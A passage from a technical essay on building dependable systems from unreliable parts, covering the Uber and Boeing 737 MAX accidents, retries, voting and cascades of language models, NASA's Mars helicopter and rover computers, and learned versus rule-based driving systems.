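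The car also had an automatic braking system made by Volvo, but Uber's system disabled it while driving. The two companies thought that the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, its system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three. More independent evidence comes from Thatcham Research, a British organisation that drove the same model of car towards a dummy on a test track. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably.

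The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted throughout the trip by her phone, which records showed was streaming a video. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and failure to address complacency. They also included the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and weak oversight by Arizona's transport department. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one.

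According to the NTSB, an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and begin to respond, which would probably have been enough. But she would have had to notice the danger herself, because the software detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact and issued its alert a second later. Earlier in the trip, the same operator took control three seconds after the system warned her that it was disengaging. This timeline suggests that an operator who waited for the car's warning could not have served as a backup, although that is an interpretation and not an NTSB finding.

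Uber later changed the software and restored Volvo's braking system. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber told the NTSB its new software would have identified the woman and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This was Uber's own claim about a crash it had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different unexpected situation.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

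Airline pilots have far more training than Uber's operators, but the 737 MAX accidents showed similar problems with using them as a backup. Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both aircraft, a system called MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was pointing too high relative to the oncoming air. Each aircraft had two of these sensors, but a high reading from just one could activate MCAS. If the pilots corrected its action and the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

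On both flights, the left sensor gave a false reading. It read about 20 degrees higher than the right one on the Lion Air flight and 59 degrees higher on the Ethiopian flight. Differences this large suggest that a check that compared the two sensors could have detected the fault and switched MCAS off, even without knowing which sensor was right.

Boeing had instead relied on the crew. In *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), the NTSB reports that Boeing assumed pilots would recognise an unwanted MCAS command and immediately act to correct it. The report gives no figure for the assumed reaction time, though later accounts often put it at a few seconds. Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator by making the aircraft's nose move down as MCAS would. It did not simulate the faulty sensor, so the pilots did not face the other warnings the sensor would cause.

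In the real aircraft, the faulty reading also made the captain's control column shake, as it does in a stall warning, and set off alerts about airspeed and altitude. This was a common-cause failure even though the backup was human, because the same faulty reading created the emergency and made it harder for the crew to diagnose.

Three crews faced the problem. The crew who flew the Lion Air aircraft on the flight before flight 610 switched off the electric control that MCAS used and landed safely. The crew of flight 610 countered more than 20 nose-down commands but did not fully counter the last few. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched off the same control as the first crew, but the nose remained hard to hold up. The flight data suggest that the control was back on shortly before MCAS acted for the last time.

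The NTSB concluded that Boeing's assumptions did not adequately account for how several simultaneous alerts affect pilots. It based this on preliminary accident reports while examining how Boeing and the regulator had assessed the design. AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms* quotes the NTSB's chairman as saying that the crews did not react as Boeing and the regulator had assumed. He emphasised that the report did not analyse the accident pilots' actions. The House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report* also examined the regulator's oversight of Boeing and how Boeing had presented MCAS to the regulator.

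Boeing classified an unwanted MCAS activation as "major" rather than "catastrophic" because it expected pilots to respond in time. Regulators' guidance allows major failures to occur 10,000 times as often as catastrophic ones. If MCAS activated wrongly as often as the guidance allows for a major failure, pilots would have to recover from all but one in 10,000 activations to keep crashes within the limit for catastrophic failures. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take about 30,000 simulated emergencies without a crash, each with all the alerts that the real fault would produce.

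## Retries, voting and cascades of models

A designer without a dependable backup may still get dependable results from components that often fail. The system can rerun a component when it fails, run several components and take the majority answer, or start with a fast model and pass difficult cases to a slower one. All three methods take time or computing power, and all work much less well when every attempt fails on the same cases.

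### Retrying after a failure

Suppose a fast component completes a task 70% of the time and takes 10 minutes per attempt, while a slow one succeeds 95% of the time and takes an hour. The fast component can make six attempts in that hour. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all six fail is 0.3⁶, or about 0.07%, so the fast component succeeds within six attempts about 99.9% of the time. It needs about 14 minutes on average, because it usually succeeds on the first or second attempt.

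The result is very different if some tasks always defeat the fast component:

| Attempts | Longest time | Success if attempts are independent | Success if 20% of tasks always fail | Success if 30% of tasks always fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 91% | 79% | 70% |
| 3 | 30 minutes | 97% | 80% | 70% |
| 6 | 60 minutes | 99.9% | 80% | 70% |

The three cases look the same after one attempt, so a designer has to measure pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, before relying on retries. In the last column, retries only add 50 minutes to each failure.

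The system must also recognise failures. Suppose a check wrongly accepts one failed result in ten. Each attempt then has a 70% chance of being correct, a 3% chance of being wrong but accepted, and a 27% chance of being retried. About 4.1% of tasks end with a wrong result, which is almost as bad as the slow component's 5%. More retries would not help, because each is another chance for a wrong result to pass the check.

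A second language model may be a poor check on the first one's answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used models as judges, marking an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own.

Retries are also dangerous if failed attempts do harm, such as sending a payment to the wrong account. The fast component's final success rate doesn't count failed attempts that are followed by a success. If 5% of failures do lasting damage, the fast component with retries does damage in about 2.1% of tasks, compared with 0.25% for the slow one.

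Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry failed desktop tasks up to five times. GPT-5's success rate rose only from 57.6% to 64.5%. If the attempts had been independent, at least one of the six would have succeeded 99.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved from 70.2% to 73.2%, and Kimi 2.5 from 50.8% to 62.3%. A single attempt with clearer instructions worked better than retries for GPT-5 (68.1%), about as well for Claude, and worse for Kimi.

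Retries helped more when the agents received feedback on what had gone wrong. All three then succeeded on 73% to 77% of tasks. However, the feedback came from a simulated user and, like the clearer instructions, used grading information that real users rarely have.

### Majority voting

Voting replaces the check with agreement between components. Suppose that three components answer a yes-or-no question, and each is wrong 10% of the time. The majority is wrong if two or three of them are wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability of this is

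3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Voting therefore cuts the error rate from 10% to 2.8%. Now suppose that three tenths of each component's errors have a cause that misleads all three. This cause is present in 3% of cases, and the majority is always wrong in those. In the other 97%, each component is wrong with probability 0.07/0.97, or about 0.072, so the majority is wrong about 1.5% of the time. The total error rate is

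0.03 + 0.97 × 0.015 ≈ 0.044

With five components, the error rate would be 0.9% if errors were independent and 3.3% with the shared cause. Adding more components could not reduce the second rate below 3%.

Running three components in parallel takes three times the computing power but not necessarily three times as long. The system should act as soon as two answers agree, because the third cannot change the result and waiting for it makes delays more likely. If each component is independently late 15% of the time, at least two are on time in 94% of cases, but all three are on time in only 61%.

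### Independently written programs

*N-version programming* applies voting to programs that separate teams write from the same specification.

In 1986, Knight and Leveson published the classic test of whether such programs fail independently, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

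Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1% of the tests. But on 1,255 tests at least two programs failed together, and on two tests eight did. If the failures had been independent, more than one program would have failed on only about 127 tests, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026).

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its results. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. They concluded that voting may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts, not that it is useless, and stressed that they had studied a single small program.

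*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three, although a smaller one can sometimes contain them.

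When Ron and colleagues tried all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 per million for single programs to 131 for groups. If failures had been independent, the average for groups would have been about 0.3. They conclude that N-version programming with coding agents is a useful strategy. However, one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and without it the average for single programs would have been about 173.

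The strongest benefit was protection against choosing a bad program. The worst program failed 10,469 times, while no group failed more than 419 times. A program as bad as the worst one has about a 12% chance of passing 200 tests, so a designer could easily choose one by accident.

Voting is hardest to justify when the reliability target is very strict. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot establish independence at that level. Suppose that three programs each fail once in 10,000 uses. If their failures were independent, the majority would fail about three times in 100 million uses. If just one in 1,000 of each program's failures affected all three, the majority would fail about 13 times in 100 million. To rule out that much sharing by the rule of three, testers would need to see about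 3,000 failures of one program without finding a shared one, which would take about 30 million uses.

### How often language models share mistakes

Using different models reduces shared errors but leaves many of them. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs for 224 problems in five programming languages. A single program passed every test for a problem 88% of the time, compared with 90% for a majority vote of three programs and 91% for a majority vote of five. These rates should be read with some caution, because by another count in the paper only about 68% of the programs passed every test.

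Voting achieved only 43% to 44% of the improvement it would have brought if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, voting achieved 27% with three programs and 24% with five. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed, where a designer might most want a second opinion.

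Kim and colleagues compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a separate set of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement could come from errors in the answer key, since two models that both answered correctly would then be marked as making the same mistake.

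Two studies disagree on whether stronger models make the same mistakes as other models. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that the strongest models' failures overlapped least with those of other models. The studies measured different things, since two programs can fail on the same input with different outputs. Designers should therefore measure the overlap on their own task rather than assume that better models, or models from different suppliers, will make different mistakes.

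A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model in the group. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of questions correctly, while a vote among all 15 was correct on 84.3%. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Adding weaker models to a vote can lower accuracy even when errors are independent. If one model is right 90% of the time and two others 70%, their majority is right only 87% of the time. But a majority of fifteen independent models, each right 70% of the time, would be right 95% of the time. Shared errors are therefore a likely cause of the poor result on Colombian law, unless most of the models were very weak.

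### The MAKER experiment

Voting can be extremely effective when errors are mostly random. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, showed this by testing a system called MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes at least 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets one move in 1,000 wrong would almost certainly make a mistake within the first 5,000.

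For each move, MAKER does the following:

1. It gives a language model the positions of the disks, the previous move and a rule for finding the next one.
2. The model returns one move and the resulting positions. MAKER discards the answer if it is unusually long or in the wrong format, because such answers are more often wrong.
3. MAKER keeps asking for answers until one is a set number of votes, k, ahead of every other. It then uses that answer as the starting point for the next move.

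If each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes go to the same alternative, the probability of choosing the right move is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

Raising this to the power of 1,048,575 gives the chance of finishing without a mistake:

| Lead required | Chance of finishing if 1% of votes are wrong | Chance of finishing if 0.1% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 vote | almost 0% | almost 0% |
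| 2 votes | almost 0% | 35% |
| 3 votes | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 votes | 99% | over 99.99% |

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, an inexpensive model, and required the winning answer for each move to lead by three votes. MAKER finished the puzzle without a mistake. This required at least three answers per move, or more than three million in total. The model could produce the votes for one move in parallel, but each move had to wait for the previous one, so at one second per move the whole puzzle would take 12 days.

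The errors were nearly but not completely independent. In two trials on the same 10,000 moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. In the full run, however, one move needed 18 votes. Discarding long or badly formatted answers also mattered, because without this step the first two votes on a move were both wrong more often than independence would predict.

Several features of the puzzle made this possible. The researchers supplied a rule that determines every move, so the model did not have to devise a plan. The positions of the disks contain everything the model needs to know about earlier moves. Each move has one right answer, and a program can easily check whether two answers match. A wrong vote does no harm, because no disk moves until the vote is over.

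The small steps were also essential. If a model with a 1% error rate per move had to give 1,000 moves in one answer, only about one answer in 23,000 would be completely right. Few complete answers would match, so voting would need far too many samples.

Most work is harder to divide. Someone planning a project has to decide what the steps are, and two good plans may not match word for word. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that a conventional program could solve the puzzle and that they tested the model's ability to follow a strategy rather than find one. In a preliminary experiment, they had models divide multiplication problems into smaller parts and vote on the results. This worked every time for pairs of five-digit numbers and about 95% of the time for six-digit ones. Multiplication also has exact answers, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that requires judgement.

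### Cascades and routing

A *cascade* saves time by using a slow model only when a fast one seems likely to be wrong:

1. The fast model answers.
2. A confidence test accepts or rejects the answer.
3. If the test rejects it, the slow model answers, and the system uses that answer.

The fast model thus abstains on difficult cases and leaves them to the slow one. If F, C and S are the times taken by the fast model, the confidence test and the slow model, and h is the share of cases that go to the slow model, then

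average delay = F + C + hS

error rate = (1 − h)e₁ + he₂

Here e₁ is the fast model's error rate on the answers the test accepts, and e₂ is the slow model's error rate on the cases it receives.

In an invented example, the fast model takes 1 second, the slow one takes 10, and the test takes almost no time. If 30% of cases go to the slow model, the average delay is 4 seconds. The number of errors depends on how well the test identifies the fast model's mistakes:

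| Design | Errors by the fast model | Errors by the slow model | Total errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast model alone | 100 | – | 100 |
| Slow model alone | – | 40 | 40 |
| Cascade with informative confidence | 14 | 30 | 44 |
| Cascade with uninformative confidence | 70 | 12 | 82 |

With an informative test, the cascade is almost as accurate as the slow model and takes less than half the time on average. Like any backup, the slow model receives harder cases than average, so it gets 10% of them wrong, compared with 4% of all cases. A designer who used 4% in the formula would expect 26 errors and wrongly conclude that the cascade was more accurate than the slow model alone.

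The worst-case delay is 11 seconds, one second longer than with the slow model alone, because a difficult case goes through the fast model first. With a 10-second deadline, the slow model alone would always finish just in time, while the cascade would be late in 30% of cases. The designer could bring the worst case back to 10 seconds by using the slow model as a hot backup, starting it alongside the fast model and stopping it if the test accepts the fast model's answer.

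A cascade could also help with the tasks that retries cannot solve. Suppose the fast component with a 70% success rate makes one 10-minute attempt, and the slow one takes over if that fails. If the system recognises every failure, the combination succeeds at least 95% of the time, and 98.5% of the time if the two components fail independently. It takes 28 minutes on average and 70 minutes at worst.

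A cascade can test confidence by asking two fast models and accepting their answer if they agree. If each model is wrong on 10% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent, about 1.2% of the accepted answers will be wrong. If three tenths of each model's errors come from questions that mislead both, and the rest are independent, the figure rises to about 4%, and the test accepts more answers. Shared errors would therefore make the cascade faster but less accurate, and its designer might notice only the improvement in speed.

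A *router* chooses a model before any model has answered. This avoids waiting for a fast answer that the test then rejects, but the router has to judge how difficult a case is from the request alone. AWS's *AGENTPERF02-BP02 Implement task-appropriate model selection strategies* recommends testing models on the tasks they will actually receive, sending each kind of task to the smallest model that is good enough, and passing low-confidence answers to a stronger one. It allows only one handover per request, to keep the longest delays predictable. AWS, which sells a routing service, gives no measurements of the time this approach saves or the errors it causes, so designers would have to test it themselves.

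The study of Colombian law gives a rough upper limit on how much routing could improve accuracy. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, so a perfect router would have scored about eight percentage points more than the best model. A real router would probably fall far short of this. If 15 models guessed at random on questions with four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time, and no router could identify which one.

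Cascades can also overload the slow model, much as the failed caches overloaded Amazon's database. If requests become harder and the share sent to the slow model rises from 30% to 100%, its workload more than triples. AWS recommends monitoring this share, because it may rise when the fast model no longer suits the work, before users notice a decline in quality. A system with a run-time deadline also needs enough spare capacity to keep the slow model on time while someone fixes the problem.

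## Choices made in spacecraft and automated cars

NASA has used the same type of phone processor in a Mars helicopter, which would fall if its controls stopped, and in a Mars rover, which can sit still and wait for instructions. Car makers face a similar choice between learned driving models and conventional software, but their cars share the road with other people. Most of these designs pair a fast or capable component with something more dependable.

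### Why space computers are slow

A particle of radiation that hits a chip can flip a bit in its memory from 0 to 1 or back. Radiation can also cause short circuits, which engineers can often clear by switching the chip off and on, and years of exposure can leave some bits permanently unreliable. Radiation-hardened processors resist this damage, but they lag decades behind ordinary ones because they are so difficult and expensive to develop and test (Verma, Nash and colleagues, 2024, *Enabling Long & Precise Drives for The Perseverance Mars Rover*).

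The Perseverance rover's main computer, a RAD750, runs at 133 MHz and has 128 megabytes of memory. The rover also carries a Snapdragon 801, a phone processor from the mid-2010s, in the base station that communicated with its helicopter. The Snapdragon has four 2.36 GHz cores and about twelve times as much memory. Overall, it is more than 100 times faster, according to *NASA's Perseverance Now Autonomously Pinpoints Its Location on Mars* (2026), from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which built both vehicles for NASA.

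Unlike the RAD750's memory, the Snapdragon's does not correct flipped bits. One simulation predicted about 4,300 flipped bits a day in the Snapdragon, but it assumed nearly the worst radiation found in geostationary orbit. For Mars, Verma and colleagues expected only about ten a day if the processor ran continuously. At that rate, a three-minute calculation would have about a 2% chance of a flipped bit.

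### Ingenuity's three kinds of processor

The 1.8-kilogram helicopter Ingenuity arrived on Mars with the Perseverance rover in February 2021. It had to fly in air 1–2% as dense as Earth's, and it was too far away for anyone to steer. Like almost all helicopters, it was unstable without constant corrections, so its designers needed controls that never paused. They also needed enough computing power to process 30 camera images a second.

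They divided the work among three kinds of processor, which Grip, Lam and colleagues, in *Flight Control System for NASA's Mars Helicopter*, describe:

- A Snapdragon 801 tracked features on the ground and estimated the helicopter's position and speed. It ran Linux, which did not guarantee when a calculation would finish.
- Two microcontrollers, each able to keep the helicopter stable, updated the controls 500 times a second. Each had two cores that did the same calculations and compared results at every step. One microcontroller flew the helicopter while the other served as a hot backup.
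- An FPGA, or configurable chip, passed data between the other processors and drove the motors. If the active microcontroller reported an error, the FPGA switched to the spare.

*Mars Helicopter Technology Demonstrator* (Balaram, Canham and colleagues, 2018) reports that the helicopter used high-reliability microcontrollers made for cars. The designers also chose a radiation-tolerant FPGA and built three copies of its critical circuits, so that two correct copies could outvote a faulty one.

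The flight controls did not have to wait for the Snapdragon. Its position estimates were always slightly out of date, so the microcontroller updated each one using the motion sensors. It could also use the sensors to cover short gaps between estimates. If 50 updates in a row failed to arrive, over a tenth of a second, it switched to a simpler estimate from the motion sensors and a laser rangefinder, and landed the helicopter within a few seconds. The helicopter also landed after switching to the spare microcontroller.

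Grip and colleagues note that Ingenuity "does not have a true safe mode". It could not switch off its controls in the air, and its battery lasted only about a minute and a half. Landing immediately might put it on a rock or a steep slope, so the designers reserved that for serious faults.

The engineers also gave the controls a *stability margin*, which is how much error in the strength or timing of corrections the helicopter could tolerate before becoming unstable. Timing matters because a late correction may push the helicopter in the direction it is already swinging. They checked this margin while randomly varying the properties of their model, typically by up to 20–30% for properties they had measured in experiments.

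They also simulated 247 complete flights, and the helicopter met its touchdown requirements in all of them. By the rule of three, the chance of an unacceptable landing was below about 1.2% in the simulated conditions. But the simulated wind had too few rapid gusts, so the simulations probably underestimated how much the helicopter would tilt.

### The sixth flight and the last one

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter lost a single camera image near the end of the first 150-metre leg of its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021. *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by chief pilot Håvard Grip, explains that every later image then carried the wrong time. The navigation program used these times to predict where features should appear in each image, and treated any difference as an error in its estimate of the helicopter's motion. It kept correcting errors that did not exist, and the helicopter swung back and forth,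 tilting by more than 20 degrees.

A small timing error was enough to make the program miscalculate the helicopter's position. At the planned speed of 4 metres per second, an error of one frame would have put the calculated position off by about 13 centimetres.

This was a silent error. It did not set off an emergency landing, because that rule was triggered by missing updates and the updates kept arriving. The stability margin kept the helicopter in the air, although its motors and power system worked much harder than usual. In the last part of the descent, the navigation system stopped using the camera, as it did on every flight, to avoid sudden changes in its estimates near the ground. The helicopter stopped swinging and landed within 5 metres of its target.

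The successful recovery shows the value of a margin that doesn't depend on detecting the fault, though one case cannot show how often the margin would have been enough. The designers had allowed for timing errors whatever the cause, so they had not needed to foresee a lost image.

Ingenuity flew 72 times, although NASA had expected at most five flights. Verma and colleagues counted at least four anomalies that engineers had traced to radiation by 2023, but none ended the mission, which lasted until the helicopter crashed in January 2024. Grip told SpaceNews that the root cause was poor navigation over "visually bland terrain", possibly combined with steep slopes. JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* explains that the camera system was designed to track features on flat, pebbly ground. It worked well on the first five flights, but the helicopter later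 flew over ground with too little texture to track. More reliable processors would not have prevented the crash, because the helicopter was flying outside the conditions its navigation system was designed for.

### How Perseverance checks its phone processor

As Perseverance drove, it increased its allowance for error in its estimated position by at least 5% of the distance travelled. After a drive of 656 metres over three Martian days, the allowance was 33 metres. The rover enlarged every danger zone on its map by this amount, which could close the gaps between them. On the third day of another drive, it stopped after 14 metres because it could find no permitted path. People on Earth then had to locate the rover by matching its photographs to an orbital map, which could take a day or more.

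JPL's engineers wanted the rover to do this matching itself. They tested their program on photographs from 264 earlier stops. In 99% of cases, its position was within about a metre of the one human experts had chosen, and it made no large errors. If future stops resemble these, the rule of three puts the rate of large errors below about 1.1%. The program could use half a gigabyte of memory, far more than the RAD750 had, so the engineers moved it to the base station's Snapdragon processor.

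The gain in speed was smaller than the processors' speeds suggest. The matching took a few minutes, but sending the photographs to the Snapdragon over a slow cable took about 30. The delay did little harm because the rover needed its position only once a day, after it had stopped, and could do other work meanwhile. That also left time for checks:

1. The Snapdragon ran the program in isolation from the rover's own software, and compared each file with a stored checksum to detect changes.
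2. It found the position, restarted to clear its memory, and found the position again.
3. The radiation-hardened computer compared the two answers. It also rejected any answer with low confidence or an implausibly large correction.

Running the program twice catches random errors, but both runs used the same photographs, map and method, so a mistake in any of these could produce the same wrong answer twice. The limits on confidence and on the size of the correction were therefore also important. A wrong position could shift the danger zones and send the rover into one.

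The team introduced the system in stages. In 2023, it tested the isolation and then ran the program on old photographs. From December 2024, it used new photographs in "shadow mode", in which the rover calculated its position but did not use the result. Nash, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *A Software-Based Approach to Radiation Mitigation for Planetary Missions*, report that the first such test failed because a photograph arrived corrupted. In the second, the system rejected the two answers because they differed by one millimetre.

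The engineers first blamed isolated radiation strikes, but memory errors kept appearing. In June and July 2025, tests found between 15 and 27 bits that could no longer hold their values reliably. The team wrote a program to keep other software away from the damaged memory. It worked in one of its first three trials. The two failures left the Snapdragon out of service until the rover received a command to use it again. After some changes, the program worked three times in a row.

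According to JPL's public account, the team isolated the damaged bits. Nash and colleagues add that this was not enough, because new damaged bits kept appearing. The team therefore stopped requiring identical answers and accepted two that agreed to within 10 centimetres. Each pixel of the orbital map covers 25 centimetres of ground, and most memory errors shifted the answer by less than a pixel, so the original check had been rejecting answers for differences that did not matter.

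The rover first used the system's answer on 2 February 2026, after a 159-metre drive. The first attempt failed because of a corrupted photograph, and the next two gave identical answers. The rover adjusted its estimated position by 1.27 metres and reduced the possible error from 8.4 metres to 1.5 metres. Two weeks later, the system succeeded without a retry.

JPL says the rover could now drive "potentially unlimited distances" without contacting Earth. By 16 February, its longest drive without human review was still 699.9 metres, the same as in 2023. Two successes are weak evidence of how often the system will work, but a rejected answer does little harm because people can still locate the rover as before. Caution did delay the system's use, however. The team had planned to begin shadow-mode tests in early 2024, and the rover started using its own answers about two years after that planned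 start.

### Learned and rule-based driving systems in parallel

Conventional automated driving software divides the task into stages, such as detecting objects, predicting their movements and planning a path. Engineers write many of the rules by hand. An *end-to-end model* is instead trained to turn sensor data directly into a path or control commands. It can learn behaviour that nobody knows how to write down, such as edging forward at a crowded junction, but engineers find it harder to work out why it made a mistake.

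In January 2026, the chip maker Nvidia announced that the system it supplies for the new Mercedes-Benz CLA would use an end-to-end model for most driving and run a conventional safety system in parallel. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that in such a system, an evaluator lets the end-to-end model drive when it has high confidence that the model can handle the situation safely, and otherwise gives control to the conventional system. The driver must still supervise the car.

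This resembles the Simplex architecture, but evaluating a plan in traffic is harder than calculating a rover's stopping distance because the danger depends on what other people do next. Huang gave no figures for how often the evaluator misses a dangerous plan or rejects a good one. Nvidia also pointed to the CLA's five-star rating from Euro NCAP, a European safety organisation, but that rating covers crash protection and driver assistance, not how reliably the two driving systems work together.

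Mobileye, an Israeli maker of driving technology, describes a system with three parts: a primary that proposes a decision, a guardian that accepts or rejects it, and a fallback that decides if the guardian rejects it. The system is wrong only if at least two of the parts are. If each is wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others, the system is wrong about 0.03% of the time.

Mobileye's scheme would have the same error rate as a majority vote among three components, but it doesn't need two matching answers. Three planners may choose three different safe paths around a parked van, leaving no majority. But if a tenth of the primary's errors also mislead the guardian, the scheme's error rate rises to about 0.13%. Mobileye tries to limit such shared errors by developing one perception system that uses cameras and another that uses radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers.

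Mobileye also checks plans against formulas for safe driving, which it calls Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Leaving out any acceleration during the response time, the minimum distance behind another car is

d = vρ + v²/2b − u²/2B

where v is the following car's speed, ρ its response time and b the braking it can guarantee. The car in front has speed u and might brake as hard as B. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second, the response time is 0.5 seconds, b is 4 m/s² and B is 8 m/s², the minimum distance is 71 metres.

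A simple program can check this formula, but it still relies on perception. If the sensors place the car in front 80 metres away when it is only 60, the program will approve an unsafe distance.

### The case for relying on one learned model

Tesla relies mainly on a single end-to-end model for its supervised driving system, Full Self-Driving. The company has said since 2024 that this model replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code. Tesla argues that dividing the task into stages throws away useful information. A perception module may output only that a person is standing at the kerb, while an end-to-end model can also use the direction of their gaze. It also argues that engineers cannot write rules for every situation, whereas a model can keep learning from the fleet's data.

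A second system also has drawbacks. If the evaluator is too cautious, the car will lose much of the benefit of the learned model, as Jäger and colleagues' delivery robot did on sharp corners. The conventional system may also perform worst in the unusual situations that the learned model handles poorly, and a sudden change of plan in traffic can itself be dangerous.

Companies that favour parallel systems reply that average driving quality matters less than rare, severe mistakes. A separate check can also stay the same when engineers retrain the learned model. This is a good argument if the check catches most of the model's dangerous mistakes, and engineers can establish that only by measuring it.

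### What crash data can show

Since 2021, the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or advanced driver assistance. These reports can reveal repeated problems, but they are a poor basis for ranking designs. They do not include the miles each system has driven, and some cars send crash data to their maker automatically while others do not, so a company with better records may seem to have more crashes.

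In October 2025, NHTSA began investigating Full Self-Driving in about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars had run red lights or driven on the wrong side of the road. Opening an investigation does not establish that there is a defect or that a parallel system would have prevented these errors.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, says it pairs learned models with a separate onboard check. In December 2025, it recalled its software because its cars had passed stopped school buses. Adding a check therefore does not prevent every violation of a clear traffic rule.

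Waymo also has some of the strongest published evidence of safety. In a peer-reviewed study of 56.7 million miles without a driver, its own researchers reported 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas. This supports the safety of Waymo's service in those areas, but it is little evidence of which part of the design is responsible, because Waymo's cars also use more kinds of sensor than Tesla's, follow detailed maps and stay within approved areas. Tesla's supervised system has a human driver who may prevent its mistakes, so its crash rate reflects the system and the driver together.

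A fair test would compare cars that have the same sensors, roads and learned model, but only some of which have the parallel system. Suppose the parallel system halved serious crashes from one per 10 million miles to one per 20 million. Researchers would need about 450 million miles from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They could learn more quickly by recording how often the evaluator steps in and simulating what would have happened if it had not.

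### Why the choices differ

Much of the difference between these designs comes from how many machines there are, how much harm a failure can do, and whether the machine can stop safely.

| System | Machines sharing the design | Worst likely harm | Response to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingenuity | One | Loss of the helicopter | Land immediately |
| Perseverance's positioning | One | Loss of the rover | Stay still and ask Earth |
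| Automated car | Up to millions | Deaths | Brake, pull over or alert the driver |

NASA could accept a commercial processor in Ingenuity because the helicopter was an experiment and losing it would not have ended the Perseverance rover's mission. The same processor needed more checks in the rover, where a mistake could endanger a mission worth billions of dollars. Because there was only one rover, the engineers could also examine each failure and adjust the system before trying again.

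A car maker has to consider even very rare failures. A fault that causes one crash every 10 million miles would probably never affect any given car, but a million cars each driving 30 miles a day would average three such crashes a day. One software update can also give the whole fleet the same fault.

Perseverance could run its program twice, with a restart in between, because it had already stopped. A moving machine needs a backup that is already running. Schoppers, Foor and colleagues, in *High-Performance Fault-Tolerant Compute Element for Planetary Science Missions*, set a target of more than 99.99% availability in flight for the computers on a future Mars helicopter that would leave its spacecraft in mid-air and land itself. During a ten-minute flight, the computers would have to be down for less than 0.06 seconds in total.

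A car is somewhere between the two. On a quiet street it can usually brake and wait, so a cautious monitor does little harm. On a motorway, stopping in a lane may cause the crash the monitor was meant to prevent, so the car must keep driving safely until it reaches the hard shoulder. Its backup needs working perception, steering and a plan, so it is much more complex than a brake. Makers of supervised systems can leave this task to the driver, but as the Tempe crash showed, a driver who has stopped watching the road may not respond in time.

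## Deciding whether to release now or wait

After designers have chosen a component, its margins and its backup, they still have to decide when to release the system. More testing may lower its failure rate or give a better estimate of it. Until release, though, the harm the system would have prevented continues, and whatever it would have earned is lost. These losses are the *cost of delay*.

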